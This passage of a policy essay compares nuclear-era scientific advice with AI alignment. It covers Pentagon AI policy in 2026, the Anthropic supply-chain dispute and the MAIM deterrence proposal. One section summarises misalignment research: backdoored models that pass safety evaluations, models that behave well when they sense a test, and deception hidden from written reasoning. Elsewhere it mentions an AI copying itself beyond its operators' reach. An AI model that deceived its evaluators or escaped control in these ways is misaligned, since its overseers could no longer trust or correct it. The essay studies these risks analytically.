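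Whether the committee was right about strategy is still disputed. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that the United States could still have waited safely, because its existing bombs would have deterred an attack while it caught up. Sakharov and York could both be right, since restraint could have been safe for the United States even if it would not have stopped the Soviet programme.

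If the committee had left strategy to national-security experts, it would have reported only that the bomb would probably work within five years. Truman would have heard a technical argument for the programme and none of the committee's reasons against it. He did hear those reasons, and he overruled the committee, as he was entitled to do.

This advice was later used against Oppenheimer. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower cut off his access to secrets, and the commission drew up charges that included his old communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer could have left quietly but asked for a hearing, which ran from April to May 1954. Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in other hands. The hearing board found Oppenheimer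 loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his attitude to the hydrogen bomb. The commission upheld the result by four votes to one, a day before the clearance would have expired. Its majority denied relying on his views about the bomb and cited his character and associations instead. The Energy Department vacated the decision in 2022, citing a flawed process.

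A government that gives an adviser access to secrets can take it away when the advice becomes unwelcome. It is harder to tell how many other scientists Oppenheimer's hearing silenced. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, note that many members of the science advisory committee Eisenhower set up in late 1957 opposed unlimited weapons testing and development. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had testified for Oppenheimer, was foremost among them. So scientists who disagreed with the Pentagon still had influence, though Oppenheimer never advised the government on secret matters again.

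### The Geneva experts and the test ban

By 1958 many people feared radioactive fallout, and both superpowers were discussing a ban on nuclear tests. The United States would not sign one until it knew how to detect violations. Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides first work out how. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, objected that technical experts couldn't solve a political problem, but soon gave in. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told reporters that he did not expect "any need for political guidance", according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*.

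Politics affected the talks from the beginning. Barth describes an American delegation with one opponent of a ban, one moderate supporter and a neutral chairman, James Fisk. The Soviets included a very senior diplomat in their delegation, while the State Department sent three fairly junior observers.

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21. Tests in the air or the oceans were fairly easy to detect, but an underground test looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph. The experts knew one way to tell them apart. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. An earthquake makes it move down first at some stations. To use this method they wanted a clear signal at five or more stations, which meant that smaller explosions required a denser network. They had data from only one fully contained underground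 test, an American explosion called Rainier, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.) Richards and Zavales describe three plans:

| Plan | Control posts on land | Expected performance |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | Would rely on existing earthquake stations to catch underground tests |
| American | About 650 | Would identify 90% of events equal to one kiloton or more |
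| British | 160 to 170, plus about ten ships | Would identify 90% of events equal to five kilotons or more, and a few at one kiloton |

The conference adopted the British plan and expected 20 to 100 events a year of five kilotons or more to remain unidentified, so inspectors might have to visit the sites. That December, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* pointed out that this meant two to eight suspicious events a month. The experts left open whether a country could veto an inspection.

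These technical talks produced some political results. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account for the CIA, lists three Soviet concessions: flights over Soviet territory with foreign observers on board, 15 to 20 control posts inside the country with at least 30 staff each, and the principle of inspection. Many of the American delegates had suspected that the Soviets wanted a ban they could secretly break, but Scoville reports that every Western representative who discussed the subject changed his mind. The Soviets kept pressing for a system that could detect a one-kiloton explosion, which they would have had little reason to want if they planned to cheat.

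In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests, in a series called Hardtack II. By January American officials believed that the same network could identify 90% of events only above about 20 kilotons, rather than the earlier five. The seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year might be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Fisk was more careful when briefing officials. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records him as saying that the new data were much more reliable than Rainier's but still very uncertain, and that further tests might change the calculations again.

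Albert Latter and others at RAND found a worse problem for supporters of a ban. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. In theory this would weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton bomb would look like a one-kiloton bomb. Some of these problems had technical remedies. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* suggested using about 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, and placing unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones. But governments would have had to accept many more instruments on their territory.

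The experts met again in November 1959 and argued over how a test's yield, *Y* in kilotons, relates to its seismic magnitude, *M*. Barth gives the two sides' formulas:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

For a one-kiloton test, log *Y* is zero, so the magnitude is 3.65 on the American formula and 4.2 on the Soviet one. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so the Americans expected 25,000 earthquakes a year at least as strong as a one-kiloton test, while the Soviets gave a figure of only 3,000 in their final report. Much of the difference arose because the Soviets left out readings from stations at intermediate distances, where signals are weak, and the Americans kept them.

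Barth finds no evidence that either side argued in bad faith, although every scientist's position matched his nationality. Bethe wanted a ban and Latter opposed one, but both defended the cavity theory, which the Soviets eventually accepted as valid in principle. The data were uncertain enough for honest scientists to read them differently, and each delegation read them in the way that suited its government.

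The American estimates were much too pessimistic. Romney had expected 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China to be indistinguishable from five-kiloton tests. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s the true number was clearly close to zero. But the 1963 test-ban treaty had already left underground testing legal, in part because officials thought they couldn't monitor it, and countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. Better seismology might not have secured a full ban, since the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed one for other reasons too.

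Richards and Zavales think the trouble starts when experts move from measuring what a system can detect to judging whether that is good enough. Seismologists can estimate how many earthquakes will look suspicious, but politicians have to decide how many they can tolerate. An alignment researcher who estimates how reliably inspectors could find a secret training run will face the same difficulty. She will also find it hard to correct her estimate once diplomats have built an agreement on it. The Soviet delegation's leader, Yevgeny Fedorov, treated the 1958 report almost as a binding contract, although much of it was based on data from a single explosion.

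### Skill in physics and skill in strategy

Physicists' prominence in such matters annoyed some professional strategists. In lectures at Harvard in 1960, the novelist and former physicist C. P. Snow called for more scientists in government, *Time* reported. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician turned RAND strategist, disagreed with Snow and others in "Scientists, Seers and Strategy", a 1963 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that skill in physics is not skill in strategy. A physicist can calculate what a bomb will do to an airfield. But deciding where to station bombers also requires comparing flying distances, warning times, costs and the enemy's likely response to each arrangement, and a physics degree is little help with most of this.

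Teller and Bethe knew the same physics but gave opposite advice on nuclear testing, so the physics can't have settled the question for both of them.

In 1963, Wohlstetter also complained about sweeping predictions that came with a demand for "urgent and sweeping action", such as the claim that the world must disarm or face annihilation (quoted in *Nuclear Heuristics*, Zarate and Sokolski's 2009 collection of writings by Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta). A strategist today could object in the same way to AI researchers who predict extinction and ask for a halt. The objection is a good reason to check such a prediction carefully, but it doesn't show that the prediction is wrong.

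The history of surprise attack is his best evidence. Franck and colleagues recognised the danger in 1945, but the only protection they could think of without a treaty was moving the cities. Wohlstetter and his colleagues concentrated on protecting the weapons that would strike back, for example by putting missiles in hardened silos, so that an attacker could not expect to escape retaliation. This was far more practical, and the United States did it.

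Solly Zuckerman, the chief scientific adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence, replied to a companion essay in which Wohlstetter attacked Snow, Bertrand Russell and the physicist Patrick Blackett. Zuckerman (1964), in *Scientists and Government*, thought these three hardly represented the thousands of scientists who worked for the British government. He also saw no reason in the essay to believe that scientists make worse policy than economists or students of politics. He argued that governments consult scientists about nuclear technology because historians can't develop it, and he worried that scientists were often too far from the decisions. Zuckerman was defending his own profession, but his point about economists is a serious problem for the case for leaving strategy to strategists. Wohlstetter showed that physicists lack expertise in strategy, but to make that case he would also have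 had to show that strategists have it. This is difficult because their theories have never been tested by a nuclear war in which both sides had nuclear weapons.

Others attacked the strategists directly. Green, in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, accused them of calculations that made sense in the short run but were irrational in the long run. His example was the American decision to acquire a clear ability to strike first, on the assumption that the Soviets could not match it. An essay in The New York Review of Books asked whether strategy was "safe in the hands of the strategists". Paul Warnke, who had run President Carter's arms control agency, said in 1987 that Wohlstetter believed in learning how to fight with nuclear weapons. Warnke added that he had never met a general or admiral who really agreed. Because national-security experts disagreed with each other, a physicist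 who wanted to defer to them would have had to choose which ones to follow.

In *Mixing Science with Politics*, a review of a book about scientists and nuclear policy, Levine focused more on who had the authority to decide than on who had the skill. He thought technical advice couldn't be separated from political choice, which in a democracy belongs to elected leaders. If he was right, neither profession should have the last word, and the useful question is what each can tell those leaders.

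Wohlstetter, who trained in logic, had learned strategy himself, and his argument doesn't rule out a scientist doing the same. Harold Brown, one of the two young physicists in Geneva who worked out the American plan for 650 control posts, became Secretary of Defense in 1977.

### How AI differs

The wartime US government owned the bomb, the factories that made it and the secrets of how it worked. It also paid the scientists, so Franck had no other employer to persuade. The government had only six copies of the Franck Report made and stamped it secret, so the scientists who wrote it could not legally take their case to the public until after the war. Most alignment researchers don't work for a government, so they can usually publish their opinions, or resign and say why. Companies can also turn a government down, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, so a researcher who persuades her managers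 may affect strategy without meeting an official.

In 1945, leaving strategy to officials meant leaving it to the people who controlled the bomb. With AI, company executives make many of the decisions about how fast to develop it and when to release it. A researcher who keeps quiet about strategy out of respect for national-security expertise may in practice be deferring to a chief executive who has no such expertise and has investors to satisfy. A campaign like the one of 1946 would also be harder now, because those scientists had to defeat only one bill in one country, while a law that binds American AI companies would not directly bind Chinese ones.

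The physicists also knew that a bomb had no aims of its own and would explode when somebody set it off. Strategists could therefore assume that each side controlled its weapons when they planned for deterrence, which some writers now propose as a model for AI. Nobody can yet assume such control over the most advanced AI systems. When Truman asked whether the Russians could build the hydrogen bomb, he didn't need to ask whether they could control it. A president who asks about a rival's superintelligence will need to know both, and will have to rely on alignment researchers for much of the answer about control.

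## What have national-security institutions done about alignment?

Leaving AI strategy to national-security experts would mean leaving it to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the analysts who advise them. This makes sense only if those people understand how an AI system can come to pursue the wrong goals and have a reason to prevent it. By the end of 2026 some of them understood the problem well, but most of those who did were not responsible for buying and deploying the military's AI.

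### What strategists know about alignment

*Off Target*, a working paper CNAS published in March 2026, shows how much strategists can learn about alignment. It starts with failures the military already understands. In 1991, a software timing error in a Patriot missile battery let through an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003, Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft. Accidents like these led to decades of investment in testing, which works fairly well for conventional software because engineers can trace its rules. They can't trace rules this way in a large neural network, whose behaviour comes from up to trillions of numbers learned from data.

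CNAS distinguishes misalignment from ordinary unreliability partly by what happens when a system improves. If a targeting system makes mistakes because it can't see well, better vision will help. If it has learned to look for the wrong targets, better vision will help it find more of them. The paper describes several ways this could come about:

- In specification gaming, a system earns a high score without doing the task. Researchers trained a robotic arm by having people rate its attempts to grasp an object on camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping.
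- In goal misgeneralisation, the score is right but the system learns something that merely went along with it in training. An agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right anyway.
- In deceptive misalignment, a system recognises that its goal differs from the intended one and hides this. Anthropic researchers deliberately built models that behaved well until they met a particular trigger. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour.

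In some misalignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be being tested more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. These findings are a problem for anyone who buys AI based on test results.

A careless buyer could make things worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they sometimes write that they intend to deceive. If officials reject any model that does this, developers have an incentive to train models not to write it down, which may leave the deception in place and remove the best warning of it.

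CNAS also thinks alignment may be harder for military models than for civilian ones. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but a military model may have to withhold information from its user, deceive an enemy or help to kill people. It must do these things only when authorized, and must not learn to deceive more generally. War also produces situations that nobody trained the model for, and the enemy will try to create more of them.

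The paper recommends that security agencies hire people who know alignment research, build realistic test environments, and run exercises in which a red team plays a model that is working against its operators. It also recommends that they buy models from at least two independent developers, so that a flaw in one company's models doesn't affect everything and one model can check another. Finally, it recommends giving outside experts security clearances in advance, in case the government suddenly needs their help.

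The paper is a competent account of the field, and nothing in it suggests that strategists can't understand the subject. But most of the experiments it cites come from AI companies and alignment researchers, and its footnotes include a LessWrong post. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, paid for it. The paper is the best evidence that strategists understand alignment, and it is also evidence that they benefit when alignment researchers and their funders engage with them.

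### Congress, DARPA and the renamed safety institute

In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. AGORA publishes the text of the law as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The committee must write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It must also propose ways to keep humans in charge of such systems and assess what adversaries are building. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee, so it has authority, but the law reserves no seat for anyone who studies alignment.

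Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign as of June 30 that the committee existed, though the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce it. They calculate that the committee might meet only three or four times before its report is due on January 31, 2027. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. The unclassified part of the report must be public, so outsiders should soon have some idea of how seriously the committee took its task.

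The same law requires a standard method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, due in June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems by January 2028. A major system is one that has at least 500 users a year in the department and is used for more than research and testing. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. CNAS raises a related concern about AI that helps develop other AI, because a misaligned system in that role could pass its faults on to its successors. The Pentagon could use such a system for years without having to assess it by the standard method.

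*AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), by the safety group Apollo Research, proposed a way to make these assessments useful for alignment. The military already tests equipment before and after buying it. Apollo suggested adding tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its operators, and tests of the controls that should contain such a model. Apollo would sensibly leave officials to decide beforehand what failure rate they could accept.

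DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded a kind of alignment research since at least 2022, when its In the Moment programme began trying to make algorithms for battlefield triage decide as trusted human experts would. Triage is a narrow problem compared with controlling a superintelligence, but the programme shows that defence agencies can fund research on making AI do what people intend. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. CNAS wants DARPA and other federal agencies to look for more such work, because companies competing for customers will probably spend too little on alignment.

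The US AI Safety Institute, a civilian body that might have advised national-security institutions, now has a different job. The Commerce Department opened it under President Biden, and Christiano worked there. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and on evaluating foreign AI. Those dangers are serious, but testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen doesn't show whether the model hides its goals. CNAS asks the centre to add alignment, including strategic deception, to its focus areas. A turn towards security doesn't have to exclude alignment. Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025 and launched a £15 million fund for alignment research a few months later.

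The United States also announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026, according to Axios. The channel has a precedent in a 1971 agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to tell the other immediately about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. An AI channel could serve a similar purpose if, for example, an American model escaped from its developer and broke into Chinese computers. But American officials would need technical help to find out whether the break-in was an accident before they could tell China that it was.

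### The Pentagon's orders in 2026

On January 9, 2026, the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued three coordinated memos, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises for contractors. In the AI strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth calls military AI a race and concludes that "speed wins". He gave several orders to that effect:

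- The department must be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and this must be a primary criterion when it buys models.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the possible barriers.
- The leaders of seven priority projects must report every month, and their reports must focus on how fast they deploy AI.
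- Within 180 days, the department's contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

In the memo's best-known sentence, Hegseth writes that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", but he doesn't define alignment, so its meaning is unclear. CNAS found that the lexicon of the Pentagon's AI office defines it as a measure of whether models represent "human preferences or values". He also rejects models with ideological "tuning" in the memo, so he may have been thinking of political bias as well as loss of control.

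Whatever Hegseth meant, the comparison is right for only some systems. Soldiers are probably better off with a slightly unreliable tool for summarising reports than with no tool for two years. This is much harder to believe of an AI system that carries out cyberattacks, because it might be able to copy itself somewhere its operators can't reach. Hegseth doesn't distinguish between the two. CNAS quotes his sentence and calls the urgency behind recent policy appropriate, but argues that alignment will matter more as models improve.

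His schedule is also far ahead of Congress's. A model released on the day of the memo could have been in use by February 2026, but the Pentagon would have until January 2028 to assess it with the new method.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon office in charge of responsible AI use was understaffed. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports findings from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. By February 2026 the Pentagon office had filled three of its ten posts for this work. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete. A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials attributed to other priorities. The council stopped meeting before Hegseth took office, so his memo can't be the only cause.

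Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, described the results of the faster approach to a House subcommittee in May. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, credits two of the office's data and targeting systems with helping American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in a few weeks. He also reports that the department had deployed over 60,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, but he doesn't discuss whether any of them might pursue the wrong goal. A witness seeking Congress's support has little reason to raise this, so his silence is weak evidence of what he knows, though it does suggest that nobody had assigned him alignment as a main task.

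The next large project is an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed on September 30 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets a target of October 1, 2027 for the command to begin operating. A new combatant command needs approval from Congress, but the project's leaders wrote that if legislation doesn't come, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". They describe the mission, without mentioning reliability, as building large numbers of cheap unmanned systems quickly and winning "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones.

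A standing directive still requires such weapons to be designed so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The deputy secretary can waive the directive's review process in an urgent case. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the Pentagon must now tell Congress within 30 days of any waiver.

### The dispute with Anthropic

If alignment researchers left strategy to national-security experts, they would still answer technical questions, so it matters how officials treat an answer they don't like. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was partly about such an answer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives a detailed history of the dispute in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

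Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These prohibitions were contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

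In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on surveillance and weapons. On surveillance, it argued partly that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to deal with. On weapons, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He wrote to the Pentagon that the company had based the limits on its knowledge of how "these particular models behave" and was not second-guessing the department's expertise in its own operations.

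Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called the concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

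The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed:

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling | In March a judge temporarily blocked the label | In April an appeals court refused to pause the label |
| Main ruling | On August 27 the judge found the government's actions illegal | On September 25 the appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one |
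| Afterwards | The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk | On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In March, the California judge called the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label for Anthropic "arbitrary and capricious", Semafor reported. The Washington court gave more weight to the war then under way. In the court's view, a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of military buying (quoted in MeriTalk). After the August ruling, the undersecretary Emil Michael announced that the label still stood (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*). Anthropic requested a rehearing (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted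 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

The California judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The official justification was four pages long, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The Washington majority was more sympathetic to the government. Judge Gregory Katsas thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Alignment researchers would recognise this fear, because a buyer can't inspect a model to see whose wishes it will put first. That gives the Pentagon a good reason to pay for interpretability research.

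Hegseth had a fair point about surveillance, since voters may reasonably prefer that elected officials, rather than a company, decide how the government uses a lawful tool. His point was much weaker on weapons, because the authority to use Claude in a weapon doesn't make Claude reliable there.

Anthropic's refusal also didn't leave the military short of models. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's AI portal on August 31. A researcher at another company who thinks its model isn't ready for some military task must now persuade managers who have seen what happened to Anthropic.

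### Securitisation, secrecy and standards of safety

Some objections to handing AI strategy to national-security experts would apply to almost any defence ministry, though another secretary might take alignment more seriously than Hegseth does.

Securitisation means treating an issue as a matter of survival. With AI, its effects depend largely on what people think is in danger. If they think it is humanity, a misaligned system in any country is a threat, and American and Chinese researchers have a reason to help each other. If they think it is the United States, the main threat is China, and misalignment becomes part of the contest between the two countries.

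In a March 2026 letter, Senator Jim Banks suggested six subjects for the new Steering Committee (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). He takes advanced AI seriously enough to ask whether AI could speed up AI research so much that one side gains a lasting lead. But he presents all six subjects as part of the competition with China, and none of his questions is about how to keep American systems under control. Some of the answers could still help with cooperation. For example, he asks how well the United States could detect a secret Chinese data centre, which an inspector enforcing a treaty would also need to know.

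Secrecy is a problem because much of what CNAS knows about misalignment comes from experiments that companies and independent groups published. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so if Claude had misled an intelligence analyst, the people best able to explain why might never have heard about it. The Pentagon has also become less open about who is responsible for its AI. In September Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website now lists only two officials, and that spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven, the military's main AI system for command and intelligence. Giving outside experts clearances, as CNAS recommends, would solve part of this problem,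 but the wider field still could not check those experts' conclusions.

Military buyers may also accept lower safety standards than other buyers would. A commander whose side gets a new system late can lose a battle, and the cause will be obvious. The harm from a misaligned model is less certain, may come years later and may fall on people in other countries. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take fewer precautions the more they dislike a rival winning, and armies dislike it more than most teams do.

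Defenders of the military reply that armed forces need weapons that obey. One participant in an online debate argued that the Department of War has the money and the motive to solve alignment, because it can't deploy systems that pursue hidden goals or behave unpredictably in new conditions. The investment in testing after the Patriot accidents supports this. An army also suffers directly when its weapons go wrong, whereas a company whose chatbot flatters people may gain customers.

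The reply is strongest for failures that show up quickly. When a missile hits a friendly aircraft, investigators know something went wrong and can look for the cause. A model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test gives no such warning, so the Pentagon could sincerely want obedience and still buy that model. Obedience also doesn't stop a government from giving bad orders.

### Should alignment researchers take defence money?

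If the armed forces want AI that obeys and can pay for the research, alignment researchers must decide whether to accept the money. Another participant in the same debate objected on moral grounds to taking the Department of War's money, and wanted to give AI firm principles of its own, such as a commitment to peace and to the law. The first participant replied that the department will build AI whether or not alignment researchers help, so a boycott would only make its systems less safe, and dismissed firm principles as a wish rather than a technical proposal.

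Leading developers already write down the principles and lines of authority they want a model to follow, then train the model on them. This training doesn't always work, but neither does training for obedience.

The argument about boycotts is better, but it depends on how easily the department could replace the researcher. If it could hire someone just as good, her choice would make little difference. Otherwise, her choice matters a great deal, and she has to consider what else her work would make possible. Making a model more reliable also makes it more useful as a weapon, and commanders may give it jobs they would not have trusted to the old one. CNAS expects this because it thinks a lack of trust will increasingly limit what the military can do with AI.

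The terms of a grant may matter more than its funder. Since 1985, US policy has been to leave the results of federally funded basic research unrestricted wherever possible, and to classify them where national security requires control. A university researcher with an open DARPA grant to study deception in models could therefore publish a method that civilian and Chinese developers could also use. The same work on a classified project might make one weapon safer, but nobody outside the project could check.

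## What happened when a safety researcher wrote a military strategy?

Dan Hendrycks is a machine-learning researcher who founded and runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The paper advises governments on how to deter one another with threats of sabotage. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google and had chaired a US commission on AI and national security. Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied data to AI developers and worked for the Pentagon. None of the three was a career specialist in deterrence. Several deterrence specialists and other AI safety researchers replied to the paper.

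### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superpowers can deter each other, but that nobody can reliably deter a terrorist group. Their strategy therefore includes nonproliferation, in which states keep the most dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track fissile material. Developers would guard their models' weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. AI companies would also block dangerous requests, the way DNA synthesis companies screen orders for known pathogens.

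The competitiveness part is more conventional. It calls for expanding domestic production of advanced chips in case of a crisis over Taiwan, adopting AI in the armed forces, setting legal limits on AI agents, and easing the disruption from automation. Wildeford and Delaney, who criticized the strategy in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, still thought many of its recommendations on competitiveness and nonproliferation were worth adopting. Most of the controversy was about deterrence.

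The deterrence part rests on an idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that races to build superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and develop weapons that overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Rivals have reason to sabotage the project in either case, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to race. One reader on an AI forum liked that officials could accept this argument out of fear of domination, even if they didn't believe that alignment is hard.

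Sabotage would begin covertly and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think the physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. To control escalation, they want states to tell each other what would provoke each step, build data centres far from cities, and allow some inspection. To protect other secrets, an AI inspector might read a rival's code and report only whether it complied with an agreement.

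*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that a congressional advisory commission recommended an American "Manhattan Project" for AI in 2024. Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose this idea, arguing that rivals would easily find and sabotage the project. They add that many researchers at American AI companies have family in rival countries, and that many others would fail to get a security clearance.

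For MAIM to restrain a state, four things have to be true:

- Its rivals can see what it is building.
- They can damage the project badly enough to matter.
- It believes that they would.
- Everyone can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

Wildeford and Delaney also question the premise that superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest. When they wrote in 2025, China was about six months behind the United States and could probably have stolen American models. They thought China could also protect its nuclear weapons well enough to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that once AI systems do AI research by themselves, a lead of a few months could become overwhelming. Deterrence specialists can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how fast AI would improve.

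### Seeing the project

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that data centres, though hard to hide, are a poor guide to how capable the AI inside them is. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. An intelligence agency that only counted chips would have missed the better algorithms behind R1. Arnold adds that at least a dozen American companies are developing advanced models, often at several sites. Spying on them is also provocative, because spies who measure a rival's progress can steal its methods.

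An agency could miss a real dash for superintelligence or mistake a harmless project for one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real dash in any year is 2%, and that the agency detects 90% of real dashes but raises a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Over 1,000 years it would raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so a government that attacked at every alarm would hit a harmless project about five times in six.

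Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments would have bad intelligence in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least recommends inspections to improve it. They are right about the first point, but bad intelligence does more damage when governments have a policy of acting on it.

It is also unclear how the inspections would start. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, points out that the argument is circular. States would gain access for inspectors by threatening sabotage, but they would need inspections to learn when sabotage is justified. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can begin with each state's own spying and later develop into agreed verification. That would remove the circularity, but states would have the worst information during the most dangerous period.

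### Damaging it

Sabotage may only delay a project. Abecassis notes that developers who discover tampering can return to an earlier version of their model. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept building AI, but more slowly. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

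Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, that most AI companies have lax security, and that a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. They are well placed to know these facts about the industry, which make serious disruption plausible in the near term. A delay could also be enough, because a state that leads by six months loses its lead if sabotage sets it back nine, unless it sabotages its rival in return.

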